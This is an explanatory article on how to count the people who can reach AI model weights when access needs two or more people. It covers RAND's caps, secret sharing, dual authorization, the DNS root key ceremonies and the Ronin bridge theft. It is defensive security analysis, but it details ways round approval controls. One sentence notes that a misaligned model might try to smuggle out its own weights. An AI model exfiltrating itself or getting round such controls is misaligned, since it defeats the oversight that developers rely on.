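# Counting who can reach AI model weights when access takes two or more people

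## Why a two-person rule makes weight access hard to count

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and they hold most of the value of that work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research institute, gave the reported training costs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra as $78 million and nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The thief also needs some knowledge of the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

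The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. The developer also can't get the copy back. Weights are files, so whoever holds one copy can make more, and an arrest does not delete the copies already passed on. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports from 2023 on a Meta model and from 2024 on a model by the French company Mistral.

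Attackers can get at weights through software flaws and stolen passwords, but also through staff. For the group of attackers that includes major criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies, RAND's experts put the chance of success by bribing or winning over an employee at 60 to 80 percent, and gave extortion the same score. These are rough pooled judgements about an average technology company with ordinary security, and "success" includes a partial step towards the weights. Developers and their reviewers count people because each person who can reach the weights is one more person to bribe, threaten or impersonate. RAND calls cutting that number a critical part of defending against insiders, and says it also helps against outsiders who take over an employee's device.

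The number of people who can access a model's weights is a crude measure, but a reviewer can ask for it, compare it between companies and track it from year to year. It works well enough as long as each person counted can access them alone.

### Twenty engineers, or nobody

Many security teams do not want anyone to be able to open the weight store alone, so they use a two-person rule, under which an action may go ahead only if a second authorised person takes part. Security engineers call this dual authorization when a computer system enforces the rule by holding a command until a second person approves it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI facilities that expect attacks by the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want dual authorization above all for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. They argue that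 private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, so one compromised employee should not be able to carry out such an operation alone. The general form of the two-person rule is the M-of-N scheme, in which any M of N named people can unlock something and fewer than M cannot, usually because each holds one part of a split key.

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights in an encrypted store that any two of twenty engineers can open together, but none can open alone. A reviewer asks how many people have access to the weights.

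When access to the weights takes two of twenty engineers, it is fair to say that either twenty people have access or none do. Each engineer could end up with the weights and is therefore worth a spy's effort to recruit, but none can take them alone, so a thief who has won over only one engineer still can't get them.

Both answers can mislead anyone who relies on them. If the answer is none, the developer could extend the same arrangement from twenty engineers to two thousand and still report zero, although the number of pairs able to open the store would have risen from 190 to almost two million. If the answer is twenty, a developer that let the same twenty engineers open the store alone last year would report the same count after adding the two-person rule. It may even look worse. If it hires five security officers whose only job is to give the second approval, and no longer lets the engineers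 approve each other, the count rises to 25 even though theft has become harder.

It helps to split the list into sole holders, who can reach the weights without anyone else's cooperation, and joint holders, who can reach them only together with one or more others. The store in the example has no sole holders and twenty joint holders. A reviewer given both numbers knows much more than one given either alone, but limits on access usually come as a single number.

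### RAND's limits, and whom they count

RAND published the best-known limits of this kind in 2024. It described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers. Its threat model excludes insiders, and RAND sets no maximum number of people with access, so the whole relevant development team may have it. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and RAND does set a maximum at that level.

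| What a person can do | RAND's cap at level 3 | Could that person obtain a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Make copies of the weights | 20 people | Yes, once others approve |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 people | Only by getting data out of a closed room |
| Run any code against the weights, with a limit on output | 100 people | Only slowly, or by beating the limit |
| Send queries to the model | No cap; the public may do it | Not in practice, short of a long extraction attack |

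RAND also sets a rule for copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Several people must approve each request, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying. RAND does not say whether the approvers are among the twenty.

That gap can decide whether a developer meets the cap. A developer might have fifteen engineers who can set up a copy of the weights, a security chief who must approve every copy, and six security leads, any one of whom can give the other required approval. Counting only the engineers gives 15, which is under the cap. Counting everyone who could help make a copy gives 22, which is over it. Counting only people who could copy the weights alone gives zero.

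Zero is the easiest of these counts to rule out. Under RAND's own rule, nobody at a compliant developer may copy the full weights alone, so a cap of twenty sole holders would never exclude anyone. RAND must have meant to count joint holders, or at least the people who carry out the copying. A cap on sole holders would also be pointless at the higher levels, where the caps still apply because each level includes the controls of the levels below it. At level 4, RAND wants guards and digital systems to stop even two people together from physically reaching the weights without further approval. At level 5, nobody, including authorised staff, may work with the system without another trusted colleague.

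This is an inference from how the rules fit together, and it leaves open whether to count the approvers. An approver may never touch the store or know how to copy anything from it, which is a reason to leave them out. But a thief who has already compromised an engineer still needs the approval, which is a reason to count them. If the approval is only a form that no software checks, each of the fifteen engineers can copy the weights alone by breaking the rule, which makes each a sole holder regardless of the policy. RAND advises developers to enforce security policies through code wherever feasible, though it does not single out this approval.

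None of this puts a developer in breach of anything, since RAND offers its levels as a rough calibration and says they are not a standard. But a developer that reports "fewer than twenty people can copy the weights" tells a reviewer very little unless it also says whom it counted.

### How few is few enough

RAND interviewed a little over thirty people, including government security officials, industry security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and reports that they particularly disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number aggressively, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a large cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND does not report how many people held each view.

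Of RAND's caps, only the one on copying is near the low tens. RAND addresses the dispute by narrowing what people can do with the weights, so that fewer need the file itself. A researcher who can work through an interface that never gives her the weights does not have to be on the short list.

Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. An expert who wants access cut to the low tens might accept sixty people if none of them could act alone, or might object that an attacker could still target any of the sixty. RAND's summary of the interviews does not distinguish between these positions, so applying the "low tens" limit to people who hold access jointly is an interpretation, and any citation that does so should say so.

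In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. They present their levels as building on the weight framework "rather than replacing it", and they expect a developer to meet an appropriate level for its weights first. They do not withdraw the caps of 100, 50 and 20, so these are still RAND's figures for weights, though they are now more than two years old.

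Thiergart and colleagues, who are not part of RAND but take the idea of "SL5" from it, use a different approach. Their newer draft is stricter than RAND's level 3 about acting alone, but its controls on access, entry and staff do not limit the number of people with access, which is what a headcount measures. At least one custodian from the most heavily vetted tier of staff must take part in every dual authorization for a weight operation, and two authorised people must be present in the secure zones at all times. A developer could fully follow those controls with ten custodians or with three hundred.

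### What "reach" should mean

The count also depends on what each person counted can do, and the four rows of the table describe very different kinds of access.

Querying is the weakest form of access. Anyone with an account can send text to a public model and read the reply, so counting everyone who can query it means counting its customers. Attackers can try to reconstruct a model from its replies, but RAND estimated that extracting all the weights this way would probably take months, even at 100 tokens per second.

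People who can run code against the weights are harder to classify. Researchers need to train a model further or study its internals, and one of RAND's suggestions is a server that accepts any code they like but lets very little data out. In one of its examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. A single researcher would then need 1,000 months, or more than eighty years, to copy out a one-terabyte model.

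Researchers could also steal the weights by pooling their quotas. RAND suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts, with fifty as an example, and fifty people using their whole quota for theft would move a terabyte in twenty months. RAND also tells developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, because a thief can use compressed weights or part of the model. At a tenth of a terabyte, nine researchers could finish within a year if nobody noticed. RAND's other example limit, a total output below one percent of the weights per year, would prevent this, but fifty quotas add up to sixty percent of a one-terabyte model per year. A developer that adopts both limits therefore has to let the total limit override the quotas. Otherwise its researchers are joint holders of the weights, even though taking them would be slow and awkward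 and no one designed a two-person rule for them.

Reading the weights directly is a further level of access. On RAND's isolated network, engineers may run whatever they want and see as much output as they want, but they work in a room with no outside connections, where security staff stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. These restrictions keep the fifty engineers from having a copy of the weights. RAND reasons that people can carry very little data in their heads or on paper, but concedes that keeping digital devices out may get harder over time.

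The ability to copy the weights is the most important kind of access, because a person who can make a full copy somewhere else can already do most of what theft requires.

From here on, a count of weight access means a count of the people who could obtain, alone or with others, a full set of weights outside the developer's control, regardless of their job titles or the names of their permissions. People who work in the closed room or behind an output limit are not counted as long as the room or the limit holds, and a reviewer should ask for evidence that it does. The count excludes AI models, though Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to smuggle itself out as a form of insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

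A developer's list may get longer if it counts everyone who can obtain a copy of the weights. RAND points out that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give the user full access to the weights and so don't fit any of its restricted arrangements. A researcher who uses such a tool on an ordinary networked machine may be recorded as someone who only runs experiments. But she can obtain a copy unless something else stops the file from leaving, and if she can do it without a colleague, she is a sole holder.

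## List the groups of people who can reach the weights together

A list of joint holders is incomplete unless it shows which colleagues each one could act with. One engineer may be able to open the weight store with any of nineteen others, while another may need one of five security officers, or two of them at once. Listing the sufficient groups records these differences. A sufficient group is a set of people who can reach the weights together but could not if any one of them dropped out. Two engineers who can open the store together but not alone are a sufficient group. The same two engineers plus their manager are not, because the engineers can open the store without the manager. A sole holder is a sufficient group of one.

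The groups that can reach the weights together depend on how the developer involves a second person. The developer can split a key between people, make a system wait for someone's approval, or require two people to be in the room. A single weight store may use all three methods.

### Splitting a key

If a developer encrypts its stored weights, a thief needs the key as well as the file, and the developer can split the key among several people. Giving each of two people half of it works badly. If the key were an eight-digit code, a thief with one half would have 10,000 combinations left to try instead of 100 million, and if either person lost their half, nobody could decrypt the weights.

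*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solved both problems using the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line.

The key in this example is 7, out of the possible whole numbers 0 to 10. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. The person setting up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, and calculates three shares.

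| Holder | Key plus slope times position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

Any two of them can find the key. Ana and Ben are one position apart, and going from 10 to 2 on this clock takes three steps forward, so the slope is 3. Going back one position from Ana's 10 subtracts 3, which gives the key, 7. Ben and Chloe also find a slope of 3, and going back two positions from Ben's 2 subtracts 6, which also gives 7 on this clock.

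Ana alone learns nothing about the key. She knows that the key plus the slope comes to 10, so a key of 0 would need a slope of 10, a key of 1 would need a slope of 9, and so on up to a key of 10 and a slope of 0. Every possible key fits exactly one slope, and all eleven slopes were equally likely, so all eleven keys still are. This depends on clock arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, Ana might have received a share of 20, which could only come from a key of 10 and a slope of 10.

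To require three people, Shamir uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and the same method works for any number M. Real keys need clock arithmetic with far larger numbers, but M − 1 shares still leave every possible key equally likely. He recommends 2M − 1 holders, which gives the 2-of-3 scheme when M = 2. In that scheme, the key can be recovered after the loss of any one share, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key.

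### Where the shares come together

Using a split key means combining its shares somewhere. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. He points out that the machine contains no secret of its own, so nobody has to protect it against inspection. But it holds the whole key briefly at each use, and a person who had tampered with it could keep a copy. If a developer combines its key shares on an ordinary server, whoever is counting also has to consider that server's administrators.

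With threshold decryption, the whole key never exists on any machine. Each holder's device applies its share of the key to the encrypted data and sends only the result to a combining machine, which turns M such results into the decrypted data.

Ana's and Ben's shares are enough for a small example. Suppose the number to protect is 5, and the arithmetic now runs on a clock with 23 hours. The encrypting machine hides the 5 by multiplying it by a mask, 8 to the power of 7. The 7 is the split key, and the 8 is a number anyone may see. Another public number lets the machine compute the mask without the 7. On this clock the mask is 12, and 5 × 12 = 60 becomes 14, which goes into storage.

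To decrypt, Ana's device raises 8 to the power of her share, 10, and gets 3 on the 23-hour clock. Ben's device raises 8 to the power of his share, 2, and gets 64, which is 18 on the clock. The combining machine squares Ana's result and divides by Ben's, which gives 9/18, or one half. One half is 12 on this clock, because 12 × 2 = 24, which is 1 on the clock. The mask is therefore 12, and dividing 14 by 12 gives back the 5. This works because the key is twice Ana's share minus Ben's, which is 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 on the eleven-hour clock that the shares use.

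The combining machine received 3 and 18 but never 10, 2 or 7. It could calculate the other three from these because the numbers are so small, but no known method can do this in a useful time on today's computers with the enormous numbers used in a real system.

The gain is limited for a count of who can reach the weights, though. Threshold decryption is slow, so a developer would apply it to a short file key and use that key to decrypt the terabyte of weights. The 5 in the example is the file key. Once the group has decrypted it, whoever controls the combining machine can copy it and decrypt the weights alone. The split key stays protected, so the next file still takes two people to open, but the scheme can't protect a file that two people have already opened.

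### Waiting for an approval

Dual authorization needs no split key, because the system blocks the action until a second person approves it. The standard reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards institute. Its control AC-3(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, calls for an organisation to enforce dual authorization for "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions".

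The organisation chooses which commands and actions AC-3(2) covers. A developer could apply it to deleting databases but not to the command that exports weights, and still truthfully report that it follows the control. A reviewer therefore needs the developer's list of covered commands and actions.

NIST's guidance on AC-3(2) suggests rotating approval duty among staff to make collusion harder. If a developer has eight approvers and replaces all of them with new people every quarter, 32 people will have been able to approve a copy by the end of the year. A list of groups therefore needs a date, and a reviewer investigating a leak needs every list from the time the weights were created. The guidance also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety demands an immediate response. If a developer writes an emergency exception for that reason, the exception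 is another route to the weights, with its own groups to list.

Approval can also take place in hardware. A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores keys and uses them internally. Its owner can set it to work only after M of N people have presented their smart cards, which is called quorum approval. The cards only grant permission, and the key stays in the device, so a group is sufficient only if its members can both present M valid cards and reach the module.

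### Two people in the room

A rule that two people must be present, like the one nuclear weapons crews follow, may need no cryptography. Suppose six engineers can log in to the machine that holds the weights, and ten other people, mostly guards and technicians, may enter the room. Nobody may be in the room alone. Any two engineers are then a sufficient group, which makes 15 pairs, and so is any engineer with any of the other ten, which makes 60 more. A guard is a joint holder even if she has no password and doesn't know what the engineer is typing, because her presence is enough to let the engineer in.

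Two guards together can't reach the weights, because neither can log in. A count therefore has to start from both the door list and the list of accounts.

### From the rules to a list

The list starts with every route the weights can leave by, including backups, and the roles each route requires. Naming the people who hold each role then gives the groups who can use each route together.

Suppose Farah and Goran may request a copy of the weights, and Hana and Idris may approve one. That route has four groups: Farah with Hana, Farah with Idris, Goran with Hana, and Goran with Idris. Any two of Goran, Idris and Jun can also unlock an encrypted backup, which adds Goran with Jun and Idris with Jun. Goran with Idris is already on the list. Farah, Hana and Jun can together sign a disk out of the data centre, but that trio does not go on the list because Farah and Hana can get the weights without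 Jun. The list has six pairs and five joint holders.

If it later turns out that Goran can restore the backup alone, he becomes a sole holder, and his three pairs come off the list because they are no longer smallest sets.

For larger pools, whoever is counting can multiply instead of listing every pair. Twenty engineers form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, where dividing by two corrects for counting each pair twice. If twelve of them may only request access and eight may only approve it, there are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs that can reach the weights.

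| Who can reach the weights | Joint holders | Sufficient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of twenty | 20 | 190 |
| One of twelve requesters with one of eight approvers | 20 | 96 |
| Any three of twenty | 20 | 1,140 |
| Any six of eleven | 11 | 462 |

Requiring three people instead of two makes theft harder, but it multiplies the number of groups by six. The number of groups therefore doesn't measure risk. Turning the list into a single risk figure requires assumptions about how likely each person is to go along with a theft.

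"Any three of these twenty", followed by the names, is a complete entry, so nobody has to write out all 1,140 trios. Shamir's paper opens with a textbook puzzle that shows what happens without such a shorthand. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, for every set of five scientists there must be a lock that none of the five can open. There are 462 such sets, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys, compared with one share under Shamir's scheme.

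The shorthand fails when people hold unequal numbers of shares. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with three shares needed to sign a cheque. With two vice-presidents and ten executives there are 17 shares, and the company could describe the scheme as "3-of-17". But only thirteen people hold those shares, and the president can sign alone. The full list is the president, 21 pairs that include a vice-president, and 120 trios of executives. Anyone counting has to check how many shares each person holds and whether shares that look separate have the same controller.

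People who have left may still belong on the list. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible even to himself. The company can issue everyone new shares of the same key that don't combine with the old ones, but the old shares still combine with each other. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a former employee who kept his share therefore remains a joint holder as long as one other old share survives. Only a new key for the weights is sure to end his access.

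### One person with two roles

Roles overlap in small teams. Suppose one of the twelve requesters, Mira, is also one of the eight approvers, so the pool is nineteen people instead of twenty. Which groups can reach the weights then depends on whether the system lets her approve her own request.

If it doesn't, there are 95 pairs, one fewer than before, because Mira can't be paired with herself. The total doesn't show how useful she is to a thief. She can request with any of the seven other approvers and approve for any of the eleven other requesters, so she forms a sufficient group with each of her eighteen colleagues, while an ordinary requester has only eight possible partners. If all twenty people held both roles, the number would return to 190.

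If the system lets Mira approve her own request, she is a sole holder. Her eighteen pairs disappear from the list, leaving 77 among the others. A reviewer who sees only the pair counts would mistake the drop from 95 to 77 for an improvement.

### What the group gets

Two developers can have identical lists of groups and very different exposure, because an approval can yield different things.

| What the approval yields | Who can act afterwards |
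|---|---|
| One logged operation | Nobody without a new approval, unless the operation itself handed over the weights |
| A session with a time limit | The person who opened it, alone, until it ends |
| A lasting copy of the key | Everyone who has the copy, alone, if they can also get the encrypted file |

An approval for one logged operation is the safest kind. RAND's rule for copying weights is an example, since each approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance. Whoever is counting still has to check where the operation's output goes. If the operation loads the weights onto a guarded server, the requester needs a colleague again the next day. If it writes them to a disk that she takes away, she can reach the weights alone from then on.

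A session's owner is a sole holder while the session lasts. If each session lasts four hours and needs a colleague's approval, the exposure is brief. But if approvals last thirty days and engineers renew them every month out of habit, all twelve requesters can reach the weights alone throughout the year, regardless of their classification under the access policy.

A requester who keeps a copy of the key can reach the weights alone. If three of the twelve requesters have kept the key from past repairs, the 96 pairs become three sole holders and 72 pairs. If all twelve have kept it, the list becomes twelve sole holders, and the eight approvers drop off because nobody needs them. Issuing new shares does not help, because they still lead to the same key. The developer has to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy every copy of the weights that the old key opens.

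### The keys to the internet's root

One M-of-N scheme has run largely in public since 2010. It protects the root key signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a DNS answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with this key. IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA is part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that oversees the DNS, and is run by ICANN's affiliate PTI. About four times a year, IANA gathers staff and outsiders for a key ceremony, where they use the key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

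IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers, each with a smart card, to switch on a module. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, making fourteen in all. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name, along with twelve backups and seven people who hold shares of a recovery key. None of them may be directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that IANA tries to have at least four officers attend in case one can't carry out the task.

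Choosing three of the seven officers gives 35 possible trios at each site, but none is sufficient on its own. Each officer's smart card stays at the site, in a deposit box inside a safe, and she keeps only a key to the box. The box opens only if a member of staff, the ceremony administrator, also turns a guard key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) bars officers from the site without an escort. Different controllers hold the combinations to the card safe and the module safe, and the administrator can enter the safe room only with an internal witness.

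A signing ceremony under that procedure takes at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of the two safes, a system administrator and three officers. Each site must have at least two people for every staff role. With exactly two in each, there are two possible administrators, one possible pair of witnesses, two possible controllers for each safe, two possible system administrators and 35 possible trios of officers, which makes 560 possible groups. Kim Davies, who runs IANA's operations, wrote in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (2020) that an off-site official also has to grant access to the room.

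The cards' PIN, 11223344, adds no protection because IANA publishes it in its policy. Eklund Löwinder, an officer, confirmed that the PIN was not secret in the mailing-list thread *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. Security depends on who can get three cards and a module at the same time.

The group gets one session, and enough officers must stay present for as long as the module is active. The policy allows the key to sign only a narrow set of records and to leave the module only in protected form, for distribution and backup. The participants take away signatures, and every officer is still a joint holder after the session.

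The recovery key is a separate route. Any five of its seven shares can rebuild it, which gives 21 possible groups of holders, who keep their shares in bank boxes or similar places around the world. For one of the two types of module that IANA uses, this key encrypts the backups of the signing key. But the backups are in the equipment safe, so the five holders also need an administrator, a witness and a controller to fetch one. No crypto officer has to be present for this. Whether such a group could use the backup outside an official module depends on the hardware, but someone counting carefully would list the group and check.

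### When the officers could not travel

In early 2020 the pandemic stopped the officers from flying in. IANA's options included using their credentials without them present, either by having them send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020), replying to Davies on a mailing list, objected that this "will shatter confidence" in the model.

IANA chose to have the keys sent, and four of the seven officers for El Segundo passed them to four staff members in Los Angeles (Davies, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, 2020). IANA told The Register (*Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, 2020) that the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which staff were to open only during the ceremony. On 23 April, seven people, all from ICANN or PTI, held the ceremony in El Segundo. The officers followed by video and could interject.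 ICANN's board had approved the plan beforehand, and Davies called the ceremony a success.

While the keys were in Los Angeles, the list of groups changed. Every sufficient group normally includes three outsiders, but now any three of the four staff members with keys could take the officers' place, so the whole group could come from one organisation. The rule was still three of seven, and a reviewer who checked only the module's settings would have seen no change. ICANN did limit the risk. Its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how each officer's key went separately to a different employee. A broken seal would also have been visible to the officer who had closed the bag.

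The group also signed material for three quarters instead of the usual one, so that nobody would have to meet again that year (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). IANA then released the signatures one quarter at a time. For months its staff could release stored signatures without asking any officer, much as an engineer with a month-long session needs no further approval.

Staff-only groups were also possible before 2020. Staff had drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned, and Davies noted that IANA had designed the sites to allow emergency operations with fewer officers than the rule requires. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff now either drill the boxes on film or, if time permits, have the officers send their keys. Such a plan is hard to avoid when the roles are spread around the world. Davies called this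 dispersal, which is meant to prevent collusion, "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from this kind of threat.

IANA can tolerate the risk of drilling because drilling is hard to hide. Davies explained that the design aims mainly to prevent undetected access, since IANA can replace a key if it learns that someone has accessed it. A developer can also replace the key to its weight store, but the new key won't protect weights that someone has already decrypted and taken. Tamper-evident bags and filmed drilling therefore protect a signing key much better than they would protect weights. If a developer's emergency plan lets staff collect absent colleagues' shares or break into the place where shares are stored, then from the day the plan takes effect, the list should include every group that could use it to reach the weights, even if nobody ever does.

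## Find anyone who can act without the second person

A list of sufficient groups shows who can reach the weights if everyone follows the approval process. Some people can get round that process, often because they run it. For example, any two of twenty engineers can open the store together, but an administrator who can add accounts to the list of engineers could add two that she controls and open it alone. She is a sole holder, although the developer would probably list only the twenty engineers.

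A reviewer can look for people like her in records that a well-run developer should already keep.

| Way round the second person | What to ask for | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the approval policy or the list of approvers | The system's own list of who can edit them, and the log of past edits | Anyone who can do this alone is a sole holder; if it takes two people, each such pair is a sufficient group |
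| Enrolling, resetting or recovering a colleague's login | Names of everyone who can do so, including outside help desks, and the log of resets | The same |
| Controlling two accounts or two key shares | One named person against each account and share, and where each share is kept | Anyone who controls enough of them is a sole holder |
| Using an emergency route that skips approval | The emergency plan, who can trigger it, and every past use | Anyone who can trigger it alone is a sole holder |
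| Reaching a copy or backup outside the rule | An inventory of copies, and the results of searches for unlisted ones | A sole holder of any copy is a sole holder of the weights |

### Why control of the approval code is access to the weights

When an engineer requests a copy of the weights, the approval software checks whether the request needs approval, who may approve it, and whether one of those people has done so. It then releases the file or refuses. Anyone who can change the software can change the result of any of these checks, and so get the weights without permission to open them.

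From level 2 on, RAND classes both direct access to the weights and access to any code or configuration files that affect the system's security as "sensitive interactions". At level 3, at least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they go ahead. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the two approvals. It warns about features that force a change through, direct access to the files, and existing software flaws that allow a bypass.

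A reviewer can ask for the log of forced changes. If the developer says there are none, it should be able to show that the feature is switched off. To identify people with direct access, the reviewer needs to know who can log in to the machines that run the approval software, including people who have never worked on its code. RAND also wants developers at level 3 to keep a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and to compare it frequently with the software that is running. Those comparisons should reveal changes made directly on a machine.

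RAND's wording doesn't make clear whether the person who writes a change can be one of its two approvers. If she can, then on a team of ten where everyone may write and approve code, any two people can change the approval software, so there are 45 possible pairs. If she can't, it takes three people, so there are 120 possible trios.

The two-approver requirement also mentions only code, but the list of approvers is often a setting that an administrator edits on a web page. A developer could require two approvals for every change to its approval software and still let one person edit the list. The simplest remedy is to require two of the same twenty engineers for any change to the software, the policy or the list, because everyone who can approve those changes is then already in the count.

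At level 4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code that controls access to the weights and that change going in, so that several people can see it and block it if it looks malicious. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

The wait doesn't remove anyone from the list of people who could change the code, because two colluding engineers can still do it if nobody else looks. A change proposed on a Friday evening could go in on Saturday evening before anyone else has seen it. A reviewer should therefore ask who gets notice of each change, whether any of them can block it alone, and when someone last did. If nobody has ever blocked or questioned a change, the engineers may be careful, or nobody may be reading the notices. The reviewer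 should also check whether urgent fixes skip the wait.

Software also enforces the waiting period, and someone administers that software, its servers and the staff login system. Suppose four people can each change the approval software alone, nine others can each alter the servers alone, and six more can each reset logins alone. The developer reported twenty joint holders and no sole holders, but it also has these nineteen sole holders. Requiring a second person for changes to the approval software would stop only four of them from acting alone.

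A reviewer has to work down through these layers until reaching one that nobody can change alone, with no layer beneath it that lets one person undo that restriction. At level 4, RAND calls for building the most critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software. It also calls for monitoring logs that the hardware makes impossible to edit, so that an administrator who changes a rule can't erase the record of the change.

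### Logging in as a colleague

People lose phones and forget passwords, so most companies let someone reset a colleague's login. Anyone with that power could log in as the colleague. If Nadia can reset logins, she is a sole holder, because she could act as both people in the pair. She would need to reset one other engineer's login if she is one of the twenty engineers, or two engineers' logins if she isn't.

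From level 2 up, RAND requires hardware security keys for sensitive interactions. A person needs one of these small devices to log in, so a stolen password is much less useful to an outsider. But the keys do little against a colleague who can register a new device in someone else's name.

The developer can require two administrators for every reset. If there are six administrators, 15 pairs could then log in as anyone, instead of each administrator alone. The developer can also alert the account's owner to each reset, which doesn't change the count but makes it more likely that someone notices abuse. A reviewer can check for past abuse by comparing the log of resets with the log of approvals. If an approval came ten minutes after a reset, from a device the approver had never used, someone should phone the approver.

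At level 5, RAND rules out recovery. If staff lose the password or security key, the data are gone for good, and no other system lets anyone request access. This closes the route completely, but it is hard to accept for a company that may have spent $100 million on the data. Splitting the key into more shares than are needed to use it makes the rule easier to accept, because nobody then needs the power to replace a lost share alone.

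### One person with two keys

Approval software can check that two accounts took part, but not that two people did. Many engineers have an everyday account and a separate administrator account, and several people may know the password of an account meant only for a program. One person can also gain access to two key shares. A departing colleague may hand his share to someone who already has one, or two holders may keep their shares in the same password manager, whose administrator may be able to read both.

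An overlap of this kind led to one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts. The company Sky Mavis created Ronin, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", and five of nine computers, called validators, had to sign each withdrawal. In theory, 126 different groups of five validators could release the money.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. If a separate organisation ran each of the others, six combinations of organisations ran exactly the five validators needed to release the money: Sky Mavis with any one of the other five, or those five together. But according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had too many users to handle in November 2021 and asked for help from Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on a list that let it sign transactions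 on Axie DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list, so it could still release the money alone.

Anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could also act without the second person. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thief tricked one employee with a targeted message, used that person's access to get into the company's systems, and took control of its four validators. The thief then used the leftover permission to get Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March 2022, the thief withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. The total was worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. In April, the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea.

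Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The theft had been on record all that time, but the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so nobody there acted on it. Reviewers who accept a log as evidence should ask who reads it.

Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would require eight signatures out of nine. That would have stopped this thief, who had five. But Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the network, and with a threshold of eight, two slow validators are enough to halt withdrawals. AI developers face the same trade-off when they choose how many people must approve access to weights.

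Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and soon set a target of 21. More validators help only if other organisations run them. If nine organisations had run one validator each, a thief who broke into Sky Mavis would have had at most two signatures, its own and Axie DAO's. An expiry date on Sky Mavis's permission to sign for Axie DAO would also have helped. At level 3, RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access and that staff renew their permissions periodically. With monthly renewal, Sky Mavis's permission would have lapsed about two months before the theft, unless someone had kept renewing it.

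A reviewer counting people at Ronin would still have had to find out which employees could reach all four validators and the server with the leftover permission. The employee the thief tricked may not have been one of them, because the thief used that person's access to break into other systems.

### Emergency accounts

Many companies have an emergency account that skips approval, so that one engineer can fix an urgent failure alone. If twelve engineers take turns on call and pass the password from one to the next, the developer can count one holder only if the password changes at every handover. Otherwise there are twelve, plus anyone who has left the rota since the last change, so the date of that change is as important as the list of names.

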